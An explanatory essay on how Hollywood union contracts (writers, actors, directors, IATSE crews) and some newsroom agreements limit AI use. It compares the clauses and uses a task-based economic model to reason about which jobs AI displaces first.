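# How task boundaries in union contracts affect which jobs AI takes over first

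## Tasks, jobs and the lines drawn in union contracts

In the last few years, American unions have begun to bargain over artificial intelligence. Film and television offers the clearest comparison, because several unions there negotiate with the same studios and have agreed to different terms. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on AI. A studio cannot require a writer to use it, and cannot hand a writer a machine-written script and pay only a rewrite fee. The 2026 contract keeps all of these terms, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide the writers' union (WGA) publishes for its members. The film crews' union, by contrast, agreed a year after the writers' deal that studios could require the use of AI. Under IATSE's *Basic Agreement of 2024*, a producer "may require employees to use any AI System", and the crew members who operate it stay under the contract.

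So a studio that wants to save money with AI faces a much smaller obstacle at the storyboard, the sequence of drawings that plans out the shots, than at the script. That difference may decide whose work AI takes over first. It may also leave storyboard artists worse off than if the writers had won nothing. Or AI might take over storyboarding at the same time whatever the writers had signed.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

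Economists who study automation mostly start from the task, a unit of work that produces part of an output, and treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A storyboard artist reads the script, discusses it with the director, sketches the shots and redraws them when the plan changes. A machine rarely takes over all of these tasks at once. It might take over the sketching and leave the rest to the artist. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that in most models the firm assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The firm still needs every task done. A car needs brakes as well as a welded chassis, so a carmaker still employs people for the tasks that machines cannot do cheaply.

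The effect on a job depends on which of its tasks are automated. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks once spent much of the day on the same routine work, such as spotting discrepancies and doing arithmetic in bulk, and computers took over that work in both jobs. Yet accounting clerks' wages rose and inventory clerks' wages fell, according to *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford 2025), which draws on the work of David Autor and Neil Thompson. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to expertise. If a machine removes the easy tasks, the remaining work takes more skill, so fewer people can do it and pay rises, whereas removing the hard tasks lets more people do what is left, so pay falls.

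The number of jobs can fall as well. TheWrap's July 2024 report on opposition to the crew deal, *These IATSE Artists Are Voting 'No' on Their Next Contract*, quotes Phil Saunders, a concept designer whose credits include Iron Man's suits. He said work that once took ten illustrators three months might take two illustrators three weeks, which is less than a twentieth of the labor. Saunders was describing a fear, not a measured result, but an occupation could shrink this way without layoffs if studios hired fewer illustrators for each new film.

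Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labor markets price jobs, not tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Often the difficulty is practical. For example, an artist who has spoken to the director knows what to draw. A contract can make the separation harder by adding rules. A *task boundary* is a contract line that fixes who may do a task, or on what terms a machine may do it. A task is *protected* if the boundary forbids automation or takes away the savings from it, and *open* if there is no such limit. By that standard, much of screenwriting is protected and most crew work is open.

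### Who the contracts cover

A union contract is a binding agreement between one or more employers and a union that bargains for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. The contract applies to everyone in the unit, including people who never joined the union. Contracts usually divide the unit's work into classifications, which are named kinds of job with their own pay and conditions. Jurisdiction is the work that a contract assigns to a particular union or one of its local branches.

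The crew contract has many of these divisions. The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) has more than 170,000 members in the United States and Canada, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved* (2026), and fourteen of its West Coast locals share the main Hollywood agreement. Grips, who rig the supports for cameras and lights, are in a different local from lighting technicians. Costume designers and costumers also belong to separate locals, while script supervisors share theirs with production accountants and coordinators. All of them form a single bargaining unit.

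Some task boundaries in these contracts have nothing to do with AI. Under the sister agreement for crews outside Los Angeles, the property master, or a properly licensed technician supervised by the property master, obtains, maintains and handles the guns used on set for the employer (IATSE, 2024). A producer has to hire one of them for this work even if somebody else would do it for less.

Film budgets divide the same workforce in another way. Writers, directors, producers and principal actors are *above the line*, while the crew and most post-production workers are *below the line*. The unions roughly follow this split. Writers bargain through the Writers Guild of America (WGA), directors through the Directors Guild of America (DGA), and actors through SAG-AFTRA (the merged Screen Actors Guild and American Federation of Television and Radio Artists). IATSE represents most of the crew. The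 Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the studios.

The contracts expire at different times, so the lines they draw may move at different times. WGA (2026) announced that its members had ratified an agreement running to May 2030. Actors ratified a four-year deal with further AI protections in June 2026, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The crew agreement ends on July 31, 2027, so the crew will negotiate again well before the writers or actors.

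Some observers disagree that the crew got a worse deal. The Directors Guild of America (2024) congratulated IATSE on "critical job protections regarding generative artificial intelligence". The entertainment labor lawyer Ivy Kagan Bierman, in Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024), praised a clause that stops producers from making one crew member write prompts that displace another. Saunders replied, in effect, that nobody could enforce the clause, because the Art Directors Guild (the IATSE local for designers and illustrators) has no minimum staffing rule and so no baseline for counting displaced illustrators. Saunders's argument seems stronger, at least for work where the studio decides on each film how many people to hire.

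Jurisdiction also protects jobs from AI less than it might appear to. A union insider told TheWrap that, on IATSE's reading, only an Art Directors Guild member may operate an AI system for concept design. Saunders worried instead that a producer might design the movie with AI before it reaches the art department. People already use AI for tasks outside their own trades. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that 43.5 percent of work-related ChatGPT messages that match some occupation's tasks involve an occupation other than the user's own. Jurisdiction rules developed to settle which worker does a task, and they work less well when a producer does the task with a chatbot instead of assigning it.

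New technology can also create work that no contract covers. Computer-generated visual effects created a non-union workforce whose members have only recently begun to organize. Effects workers at Apple Studios won their first IATSE contract in autumn 2026, and it includes some terms on AI (Labor Heritage Foundation, *Apple Studios Visual Effects Workers Secure First IATSE Contract*, 2026).

Outside Hollywood, most American jobs have no union contract to draw lines between tasks. Unions represented 11.2 percent of US wage and salary workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). That is 16.5 million people, including 1.8 million who report no union membership but whose jobs a union contract covers. The share was 6.8 percent in the private sector. In motion pictures and sound recording it was 12.8 percent, up from 10.2 percent in 2024, but these two figures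 are rough because the survey excludes the self-employed and reaches few film workers. The occupations where AI can do the most tend to be well paid, and many of them have very little union representation. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* puts it at 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. Even if contract lines fully determined the order of automation wherever they exist, they would directly affect only about a ninth of wage and salary workers.

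Contracts also affect automation through pay. Economists use *rent* for the part of a worker's pay that exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere. Unions often win rents for their members, and an employer who automates a task saves the rent along with the ordinary wage. Full-time union members had median weekly earnings of $1,404 in 2025, against $1,174 for nonunion workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that this gap also reflects differences in occupation, age, region and firm size, so it is a poor measure of the rent. The incentive to save the rent is a problem for film crews, because a task that pays union rates and has no boundary around it is especially attractive to automate.

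### What protecting some tasks could do to the others

When a contract protects one group's tasks, the open tasks nearby could fare in three different ways.

*Sorting* means that AI takes over open tasks first only because protected tasks are off limits. For example, a studio starts using AI for storyboards in 2026, just as it would have without a writers' contract, while people still write its scripts.

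*Diversion* means that AI takes over open tasks sooner, or more fully, than it would if the other tasks were unprotected. Here a studio that cannot save on scripts sets its AI team to work on concept art, which it would otherwise have left to illustrators for several more years.

*Shared protection* means that protecting one task also protects other jobs that depend on a person doing it. For example, if a human actor plays a scene, somebody has to do the actor's make-up, fit the costume and record the voice.

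Sorting requires only that the boundary work. Diversion requires a reason why a rule about scripts would change the payoff from automating concept art, since a studio should want AI concept art if it saves money, whatever the writers have won. One possible reason is that the studio has a limited budget and staff for AI projects, or a savings target that it must meet somewhere. Work may also move between senior and junior people. The working paper *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) contains a theoretical result of this kind, in which protecting a bundle "can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role" that used to do the automated task. In film, a protected writer who chooses to use AI, as the contract allows with the company's consent, might take over the checking of drafts from a script coordinator, a crew member who lacks that protection.

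How much a protected task also protects other jobs probably depends on where it falls in production. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps and finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighboring ones. A step that must stay human can therefore interrupt a series of automated steps. Actors work in the middle of a shoot, alongside dozens of crew members. Writers mostly finish near the start, and a studio could in principle send a human-written script straight to a video generator. So the actors' limits on digital replicas should protect more crew jobs than the writers' limits do. In advertising, TheWrap cited an example of production without such protection, a Toys "R" Us commercial made with generative AI and no crew.

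The order in which AI takes over jobs isn't enough to tell these effects apart. Suppose AI takes over concept art years before screenwriting. Sorting and diversion both predict that, but it could also happen simply because pictures are easier to automate than plots. A market without contract lines gives some idea of what the order would be otherwise. On the freelance platform Upwork, Chin and colleagues found that between early 2023 and early 2025 postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while video and animation postings grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Blog posts and product descriptions are very different from screenplays, so this is weak evidence about Hollywood, but it counts against the idea that AI would have taken over film's visual work before its writing even without contract lines.

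A better test would follow the same open task in two settings, one where the surrounding work is protected and one where it isn't. For example, it could compare storyboarding for studio films with storyboarding for advertising or video games, before and after 2023. If AI spread at the same pace in both, sorting would be the best explanation. Faster adoption in studio films after the writers' deal would suggest diversion, and slower adoption would suggest shared protection. Different effects could also act on different crafts at the same time, so it would be worth comparing jobs within film too, with make-up and costume, which need a live actor, set against concept art, which does not.

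Clean comparisons will be hard to find. The writers won their limits less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so the contract and the technology arrived almost together. Studios may also have agreed most readily to limits on tasks they had no plans to automate, so a protected task that stays human might have stayed human without the limit. Union rents could lead studios to automate expensive crew work sooner than cheap nonunion work, for reasons unrelated to the writers. The industry is also shrinking, so a fall in crew employment is not by itself a sign of AI. When the writers ratified their 2026 contract, the guild's president, Michele Mulroney, spoke of "industry contraction".

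Researchers would learn more from records of what studios spend on AI, and on which tasks, than from job counts. The crew agreement for productions outside Los Angeles already requires employers to share some of this information. Each employer must meet with IATSE every quarter, if the union asks, and identify the significant AI systems it uses or intends to use. The union's representatives must first sign a confidentiality agreement.

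## What current contracts say about AI

An employer who automates a task saves some of a worker's pay but must pay for the machine. A contract clause can change which tasks are automated first only if it changes that trade-off. In Hollywood, the writers' terms remove most of the saving, while the crew terms mostly leave it intact and specify who operates the machine.

### Writers: full pay for fixing a machine's draft

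The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the studios added rules on AI to their contract, as Article 72, in the deal that ended the 2023 strike. In WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), the memorandum that records the deal, the companies agree that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a "writer". Text from an AI system is therefore not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that determines pay, credit and rights.

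The definition affects how much film writers are paid. Each kind of work has its own minimum fee, and the minimum for a rewrite is lower than the minimum for a screenplay. Without Article 72, a studio could generate a screenplay with AI, hire a writer to make it usable and pay the rewrite fee. In the memorandum's worked example of this case, the company must pay the writer the full screenplay minimum, plus a further sum that goes to writers who start without any assigned material. If the company later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the second writer gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, since a human draft now exists.

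Suppose an original screenplay costs $100,000, a rewrite costs $40,000 and an AI draft costs $1,000. Without the rule, a studio that starts from the AI draft spends $41,000 and saves $59,000. With the rule, it spends $101,000, which is $1,000 more than it would have spent without the draft. The studio might still want the AI draft, perhaps to show the writer what sort of film it has in mind or to get a finished script sooner, but it can't use the draft to cut the writer's fee.

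The rules for credit are similar. Source material such as a novel can affect who gets credit for a story, and writers of original stories keep "separated rights", which can bring payments for sequels. Under Article 72, AI text does not count as source material and cannot cost a writer these rights. Otherwise, a studio could reduce its later payments by using AI to write the story. In the memorandum's other example, a company that gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks for a television script must pay the minimum for both the story and the script.

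The rule covers only AI text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". A studio might try to get around it by putting an AI story online and then treating it like a published novel. The companies agreed not to publish AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision", so the guild would have to show that the studio published the story for that purpose.

Article 72 allows a writer to use AI if the company consents, and the resulting script counts fully as literary material. A writer on a flat fee who uses AI to finish in half the time earns the same fee. The company cannot require a writer to use a text generator as a condition of employment, although it can require the use of a program that checks for plagiarism. Article 72 protects writers' pay much more firmly than it protects the human authorship of scripts, so AI could end up doing much of the drafting in a protected occupation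 if enough writers chose to use it.

The contract also guarantees writers only the union minimum, so a studio that would normally pay a well-known writer far more could offer less for fixing an AI draft. Article 72 also does not forbid a studio to film an AI script that no writer has touched. Copyright probably does more than the union's terms to discourage that. The studios kept the right to reject any use of AI that could harm "the copyrightability or exploitation of the work", and a studio that might not own its script has a reason to hire a writer even without the union's terms.

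Pay rules also don't set how many writers a studio must hire, but television has a separate rule that does. Many series must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, the writer-producer who runs the series. According to WGA's summary of the 2026 deal, the studios agreed to extend this requirement to more pay-TV and streaming series from January 2027. The rule isn't about AI, but a studio can't use AI to go below the minimum. The 2026 deal also sets a new minimum for "page one" rewrites, in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. It starts at $57,500 for a high-budget feature and $31,500 for a low-budget one. This makes it less attractive to hire someone to write what is really a new screenplay and call it a rewrite, whether a person or AI wrote the old one.

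The main AI addition in 2026 concerns training data. Under the new memorandum (WGA, 2026), a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system that produces new material. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, including any payment. The duty applies only when an unaffiliated firm pays the company for the license and the AI system is available to the public, so a studio that trains a private model on its own scripts doesn't have to notify the guild under this clause. Article 72 leaves writers free to argue that training on their work infringes rights they kept.

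The unions also wanted a share of AI licensing money. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reports that the studios' negotiators refused to share revenue from public-facing AI models because the studios had not yet worked out how to earn any. Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI had collapsed earlier in the year, after OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. For now the notice rule places almost no burden on studios. It could matter more in 2030, when the guild would know from the notices which licenses exist and could ask for a share of the revenue.

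The WGA also tries to protect writers in situations its contract barely covers. Its member guide, updated in November 2026, tells writers to refuse if a studio asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, even on Zoom. The guild argues that a transcript amounts to written material the writer has handed over for free.

### Actors: consent, pay and an undefined standard

Actors' new contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, treats two kinds of machine substitute very differently. A *digital replica* copies the voice or likeness of a particular actor. A *synthetic* is a generated character that looks like a real person but isn't recognizable as any particular person. Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, according to Screen Daily.

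The union's earlier bulletin, SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), distinguishes replicas that a producer makes in connection with an actor's job on a film from replicas that exist independently of it, such as one the actor already owns. Under the 2023 contract, producers needed consent to use an independent replica and had to pay into the actors' benefit funds, but the producer and actor could agree on any fee. Under the 2026 contract, producers must pay at least the day performer rate, and they owe residuals (payments for reuse) wherever a live performance would have earned them, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). This works like the writers' pay rule, though less completely, because a producer may still save money by paying one day's rate for a replica whose work would have kept the actor on set for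 a week.

Several other changes close loopholes. Software can now build a replica from existing footage without scanning the actor, and the new contract gives actors the same rights over these replicas as over scanned ones. Producers may digitally alter a performance without asking the actor again, as long as the result stays close to what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Previously, a producer could have rewritten the script after the shoot and altered the performance to match. Under the 2026 terms, only a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene counts.

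For productions that begin shooting on or after July 1, 2027, a producer also needs the on-screen actor's consent to use a replica to dub the performance into another language. The voice actor who would otherwise have recorded the dub has no such right, so the clause lets one performer decide whether to automate another's work.

Producers also agreed not to use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor could have refused both the use and the work. This short clause may be important because strikes hurt studios by stopping production. If studios could keep producing with members' replicas, the union would have much less bargaining power when it next sought limits on AI.

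The rules for synthetics were harder to agree on. The union had expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. A producer who used a synthetic would have paid the amount a union actor would have earned into a fund. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider it because they regarded the use of synthetics as hypothetical. They agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If they disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may be more than the human actor would have earned.

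The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", which seems very subjective. The union can reasonably argue that making a film cheaper doesn't count. A producer must show that the synthetic adds something compared with both the real actor in person and a digital replica of that actor, which suggests that the test is about what appears on screen. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that producers usually justify synthetics by pointing to things that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a human to do. A replica could do most of those too, and the union would ask why the producer hadn't used one. Nobody will know how much value is enough until an arbitrator rules on a case.

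Crabtree-Ireland treats the uncertainty as an advantage, because a company that can't predict the ruling is taking a risk. Whether he is right depends on the likely damages and the delay. Suppose a role would pay an actor $10,000 and a synthetic costs $500. The Tilly Tax would have raised the cost of the synthetic to $10,500. Under the actual rule, the producer pays $500 plus any damages, and also faces a delay that Crabtree-Ireland puts at about a month. If the producer expects to lose half of such cases and pay $20,000 each time, expected damages are $10,000, and the rule deters as well as the tax even without the delay. If the producer expects to lose one case in ten, expected damages are $2,000, and the synthetic still saves most of the money. The delay could be decisive for a production that has already booked its sets and cast, but might matter very little for one that planned to use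 the synthetic from the beginning.

Ivy Kagan Bierman, the entertainment lawyer who had praised the crew deal, told TheWrap that the process lets both sides settle real cases as the technology changes and make the rule more concrete in the next contract. That seems fair, but the actors then depend on the early cases going well.

The contract makes replicas more attractive than synthetics, because the actor is paid for a replica and must usually consent to it. This is good for actors but less clearly so for the crew. A replica built from existing footage may need no make-up, costume, lighting or sound for the new scene, even if the producer pays the actor in full. The actor's protections therefore also protect the crew only if they keep the actor on set, which a rule that protects only the actor's pay might not do.

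### Directors: control of the footage, however it is made

The directors' contract has the plainest prohibition. In 2023 the Directors Guild of America (DGA) became the first Hollywood union to negotiate terms on generative AI, and the studios agreed not to delegate members' work to it. The 2026 contract renews those terms, which the guild's announcement describes as a guarantee that members' work "must continue to be performed by a person" (DGA, 2026).

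The new DGA contract extends directors' control to any AI-generated footage. *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), the guild's guide for television directors, states that "in essence, 'footage is footage'" and that the director directs it whether it comes from a camera or a computer. While negotiating a director's employment, a studio must also disclose whether and how it will use AI on the project. The Miami Herald reports that studios must notify the guild if they license directors' work to train AI systems, and that employers will pay for a program to build directors' AI skills.

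The Directors Guild's AI protections cover directing very well, because a production has one director and anyone can see whether that person is there. They do much less for the crew who would have made the footage. A director can sit with an AI operator and approve generated shots without a camera operator, grip or lighting technician, and the studio will still have kept its agreement with the guild. TheWrap's *Directors Guild Begins Final Stage of 2026 Hollywood Labor Contract Cycle* observed that three years of such protections had not stopped studios from exploring uses of AI that could cut out crew work.

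The directors' prohibition also separates two similar jobs in the production office. The guild represents assistant directors, who plan the shooting schedule, as well as directors. Production coordinators, who handle much of the related paperwork, bargain through IATSE. The studio can't give the assistant director's work to generative AI, but it can require the coordinator to use an AI system. Because the two jobs share a lot of administrative work, comparing them would be a better way than comparing scripts and storyboards to test whether contract boundaries affect which jobs AI takes over.

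### Film crews: the operator stays covered

IATSE's agreement for productions outside Los Angeles contains a full article on AI (IATSE, 2024). It lets studios require the use of AI and preserves their right to use new technology "including in connection with creative elements". It also has a *coverage clause*, which keeps whoever operates the new tool under the contract, with union pay and conditions. The clause does not limit how much work the tool replaces.

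A coverage clause prevents a studio from moving the work to non-union operators and saving the difference in pay. But it doesn't affect the larger saving, which comes from employing fewer people. If two illustrators with an AI system replace ten without one, the two keep their union rates and benefits, and the studio saves the pay of the other eight.

Besides the displacement rule, which bans making one employee write prompts that displace another, the article gives the crew a few other rights. An employee who must use AI can ask for a consultation, if the production schedule leaves time for one. Employers must also cover the employee's legal costs if someone sues over the AI's output, unless the employee was grossly negligent or broke company policy. This helps workers who fear a copyright claim, but it also removes one of the better reasons they might have had for objecting to the tool.

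The article gives crew members a firm right of refusal only over scans of themselves. A studio needs an employee's consent to scan the employee's face or voice for use in a film, and it can't make consent a condition of the job. Crew members have no equivalent right over drawings, models or other work, so a costume designer can't refuse to work from AI-generated designs.

Enforcement is the weakest part. The union can take a violation to arbitration, and the arbitrator can award money but cannot stop an employer from using an AI system or limit how it does so. A studio that broke the displacement rule would have to pay compensation but could keep using the system. The compensation would be low unless the union could show who lost work and how much.

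A side letter preserves the union's right to bargain over the effects of AI on its members, to the extent the law requires such bargaining. An employer does not have to bargain over these effects while it is trying out an AI system mainly to see whether it works, even if covered employees are temporarily testing it on real productions. This exception makes sense for short trials, but the side letter sets no specific time limit, so a union might find it hard to say when a trial has become ordinary use.

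The parties also agreed that the "preferred method" of dealing with AI's impact is training. A joint committee plans programs that teach people to use AI in their current classification or to move to another one. Phil Saunders, the concept designer who campaigned against the deal, doubted that the training would help. He told TheWrap that learning earlier, complicated software expanded his skills, as happened when computer graphics arrived, but that his 11-year-old could type a prompt as well as he could. If he is right about his own craft, training can't protect the pay of concept artists, because nearly everyone has the skill it teaches. Training to move into another craft might still be useful if that craft is hiring.

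### The dispute in the Art Directors Guild

Saunders was part of a wider opposition to the contract in the summer of 2024. Members of the Art Directors Guild's Set Designers Council circulated a memo urging a vote against ratification. They argued that actors had kept control of their own images, while designers had won no protection for the way they design, build models or draw. IATSE said the guild had not authorized the memo's release. Eight council members from the illustrators' and matte artists' craft then signed their own memo.

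Zach Berger, the lead creature designer on *Avatar: The Way of Water*, had served on the guild's AI task force. He wrote that he could find none of its proposals in the tentative deal and that he thought the crew should at least have matched the writers' terms. Three people with knowledge of the preparations said IATSE's local task forces had drafted proposals similar to those terms, but none of them could say when the proposals had dropped out.

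Saunders raised the most serious objection, which was that nobody can enforce the displacement rule without minimum staffing. A firm minimum would at least partly fix this, because if every film above a certain budget had to employ four illustrators, the union could count them. Studios would resist paying for four on a film that needed only one, and a minimum low enough to suit every film would protect few jobs on the large ones. The writers won a minimum in television, where many series need a similar group of people each season. Design work varies much more from film to film, so a good rule for it would be harder to write.

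IATSE answered that its jurisdiction keeps the tool in members' hands. It cites conversations that both sides held on the record during the talks, which unions can use in later disputes. Saunders was unconvinced: "if it's not in the language, it doesn't exist". Another line in the AI article provides that nothing in the article changes the scope of coverage under the agreement. The union can therefore argue that concept design belongs to its members as much as before, whether or not AI is used. A producer can reply that the article gave the union no new claim to pictures that the producer generates before design work starts.

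One explanation for the crew's weaker terms, which TheWrap points out, is that the writers' guild represents only writers, whereas IATSE needed language broad enough for script coordinators, grips and sound editors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the directors' guild covers several jobs and still won a general rule against handing their work to generative AI. Bargaining power must also have mattered, since the 2023 writers' and actors' strikes shut the industry down for a combined 191 days, while IATSE reached its deal a year later without a strike. Some members may also have cared more about money than about AI. The contract raised minimum pay by 7 percent in the first year, followed by 4 and 3.5 percent, and the storyboard artist Chris Brandt expected it to pass easily even though he saw no future for himself in the industry if it did.

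The Animation Guild, an IATSE local that negotiates its own contract, ratified terms in December 2024 that follow the crew model, with notice and consultation when a studio requires an artist to use generative AI. The terms give artists no right to refuse, and several prominent members campaigned against the deal for that reason. Animation has no live actors, so a rule that keeps a human performer on a set does not help the artists who draw its characters.

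### Newsrooms: notice, oversight and limits on layoffs

Journalists have negotiated over AI one employer at a time, so their terms vary more. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) says its eastern branch, which also represents journalists, has AI protections in multiple online media contracts. Two newsroom agreements include approaches that the film crews' contracts don't.

Politico's union contract requires sixty days' notice before the company introduces AI that would materially affect members' work, and human oversight when AI assists with newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had violated these terms by publishing AI-generated live summaries of political events in 2024 and launching an AI tool that wrote reports for subscribers. The ruling showed that notice and oversight rules are enforceable, but it came more than a year after the first summaries appeared. A notice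 clause like this can delay an employer that complies by sixty days, but an employer that ignores it may use the product extensively before an arbitrator rules.

The union contract at Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and Mashable, bars the company from laying members off or cutting their base pay because of generative AI. This removes most of the saving from automating current members' work. But the clause doesn't require the company to replace people who leave, so the staff could still shrink through resignations and retirements. The same clause would do very little for a film crew, because most crew members are hired for a single production and a studio can hire fewer of them for the next film without laying anyone off.

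### How the clauses compare

Unions can also detect violations of some clauses more easily than others. A writer who receives a rewrite fee for fixing an AI draft can compare the payment with the contract minimum, and the studio must disclose where the draft came from. It is also easy to check whether a production has two writers. But an illustrator who was never hired may not know that the job would have existed, and the studio has no duty to say so. IATSE and each employer can discuss how many jobs AI has affected at their quarterly meetings, but the employer doesn't have to provide a figure.

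Most of the terms unions added in 2026 have little effect on the cost of automation. The exceptions are the pay floor for replicas and the rule on synthetics, which can both make a machine performance cost as much as a human one. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a review by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, describes the year's deals as focused on how companies govern their use of AI. The new terms on training licenses, meetings and skills programs fit that description. Jackson Lewis expects unions to keep pressing to preserve their members' work. The next large test will be the crew's negotiations in 2027.

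| Type of clause | Effect on the saving from automation | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on machine output | The employer can't use a machine for the task at all, or only under stated conditions | Directors' work; synthetic actors without "significant additional value" | The tasks of people who support the protected worker |
| Pay parity | The employer owes the worker about as much as if there were no machine | Full screenplay fee for reworking an AI draft; day rate for an actor's independent replica | Pay above the minimum, the number of workers, and jobs nearby |
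| Staffing minimum | The employer must pay a set number of people, whatever the machine can do | Two writers plus a showrunner during production of many series | Any job above the minimum |
| Coverage clause | The saving remains, but the people who operate the machine get union pay | IATSE crews; the Animation Guild | How many operators the employer needs |
| Notice and training | The employer bears a delay or a modest cost | Politico's sixty days; IATSE's training committee; notice of training licenses | The decision to automate |

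## What task-based economic models predict

Contract clauses may change the order in which AI takes over jobs, depending on how a studio chooses which tasks to automate. Of the economic models of that choice, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's fits union contracts best because it includes rents.

### How firms choose between workers and machines

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), firms make a single good out of many tasks. The tasks are complements, so a firm can't easily make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another. Each group of workers is better at some tasks than at others, and firms assign each task to the group or machine that can do it at the lowest cost.

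The cost of using a worker starts with the group's base wage, *w*, which its members earn in tasks that pay no rent. The model multiplies the base wage by a wedge, μ, which is 1 for a task that pays no rent and 1.25 for a task that pays 25 percent above the base. If a worker produces ψ units of the task, each unit costs the firm *w*μ/ψ. For example, a storyboard artist with a base wage of $400 a day and a wedge of 1.25 earns $500. If the artist draws 20 panels a day, each panel costs $25.

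A machine costs 1/*q* and produces ψₖ units, so each unit costs 1/(*q*ψₖ). If *q* is zero, no machine can do the task at any price. New technology raises *q* above zero for some tasks, and firms then automate the tasks for which

*w*μ/ψ ≥ 1/(*q*ψₖ)

A firm automates a task if the labor cost is at least as high as the machine cost. An AI system that draws panels for $15 each would replace the artist, but one that draws them for $30 each would not.

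A rent raises the cost of labor but not the cost of AI, so firms are more likely to automate a task that pays a rent than an identical task that doesn't. Suppose AI becomes able to do a large number of tasks. Half cost $20 each by hand. The other half would also cost $20 each, but a 25 percent rent raises that to $25. If the AI's cost varies evenly from $10 to $30 across the tasks in each half, firms automate 50 percent of the tasks without a rent and 75 percent of those with one. Acemoglu and Restrepo's targeting result is that automation falls disproportionately on the tasks that pay the highest rents. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016 the loss of these rents offset most of the productivity gain from automation in the United States.

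Acemoglu and Restrepo's result that automation targets high-rent tasks depends on an assumption they call neutral inventions. Within each group of workers, new technology must be as likely to reach high-rent tasks as low-rent ones, and the rents must be unrelated to how productive workers and machines are. This assumption helps isolate the effect of rents but is doubtful for a film crew. Grips and make-up artists earn union rates for physical work that a text or image generator can't do. If most of the rents in film belong to physical work, AI could take over lower-rent tasks first because it can do them. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that the targeting result can fail if the new technology is skewed strongly enough toward low-rent tasks. The prediction is therefore more reliable for comparing two tasks that AI does equally well, such as storyboarding with and without a union contract, than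 for ranking every job on a set.

### What each clause does to the rule

A union premium raises the wedge μ, which makes automation more likely. Acemoglu and Restrepo list national union contracts, licensing rules and bargaining within the firm among its possible sources.

A ban, such as the directors' rule, has the same effect as setting the machine's productivity at that task to zero, which makes the cost of using it infinite. However large a pay premium directors win, a studio is therefore no more likely to automate their work, at least while the ban lasts.

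Pay parity adds the labor cost to the machine cost, so using AI always costs more than doing the task by hand. A staffing minimum does the same for the jobs it covers. In the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), an employer gives all of a task to the cheapest option unless such a minimum requires people to do part of it.

In the rule, a coverage clause changes only the pay of the machine's operator, which is part of the machine cost. Suppose $5 of the $15 cost of an AI storyboard panel goes to a non-union operator. If the contract requires a union operator who earns 25 percent more, the panel costs $16.25, still far below the $25 cost of a human-made panel. The clause could stop automation only where AI is barely cheaper than people or where the operator's time is most of the cost.

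In the model, then, the IATSE agreement raises the labor side of the comparison and leaves the machine side almost unchanged.

### Protecting one task out of three

Suppose a film needs three tasks. Task A costs $100 by hand and $40 with AI. Task B costs $60 by hand and $30 with AI. Task C costs $50 by hand, and AI can't do it. Without a contract, the studio automates A and B, and the film costs $120.

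If a union contract protects A, the studio still automates B because that saves $30, and the film costs $180. The workers who do B lose that work at the same time as they would have without the contract. AI takes over B before A only because the contract delays the automation of A, which is an example of sorting.

Suppose instead that the studio has enough staff for only one AI project this year. If A is open, the studio automates A, because that saves $60 and automating B would save only $30. If A is protected, the studio automates B. This is diversion, because the workers who do B would have kept their jobs this year if the workers who do A had not won protection.

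Protecting one task can also protect another. Suppose a new AI method, perhaps a video generator, can do tasks A, B and C together for $100. With no contract, the studio would choose it over spending $120 on separate tools for A and B and workers for C, so the workers who do C would lose jobs that no separate tool could have replaced. If the contract protects A, the studio must spend $100 to have A done by hand, and buying the new method for B and C would bring the total to $200. Automating only B is cheaper, at $180 in total, so the workers who do C keep their jobs.

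| What the studio can do | With A open | With A protected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use separate AI tools without limit | AI does A and B; the film costs $120 | AI does B; the film costs $180 | Sorting |
| Use one AI tool this year | AI does A; the film costs $150 | AI does B; the film costs $180 | Diversion onto B |
| Also buy one method that does everything for $100 | AI does A, B and C; the film costs $100 | AI does B; the film costs $180 | Shared protection of C |

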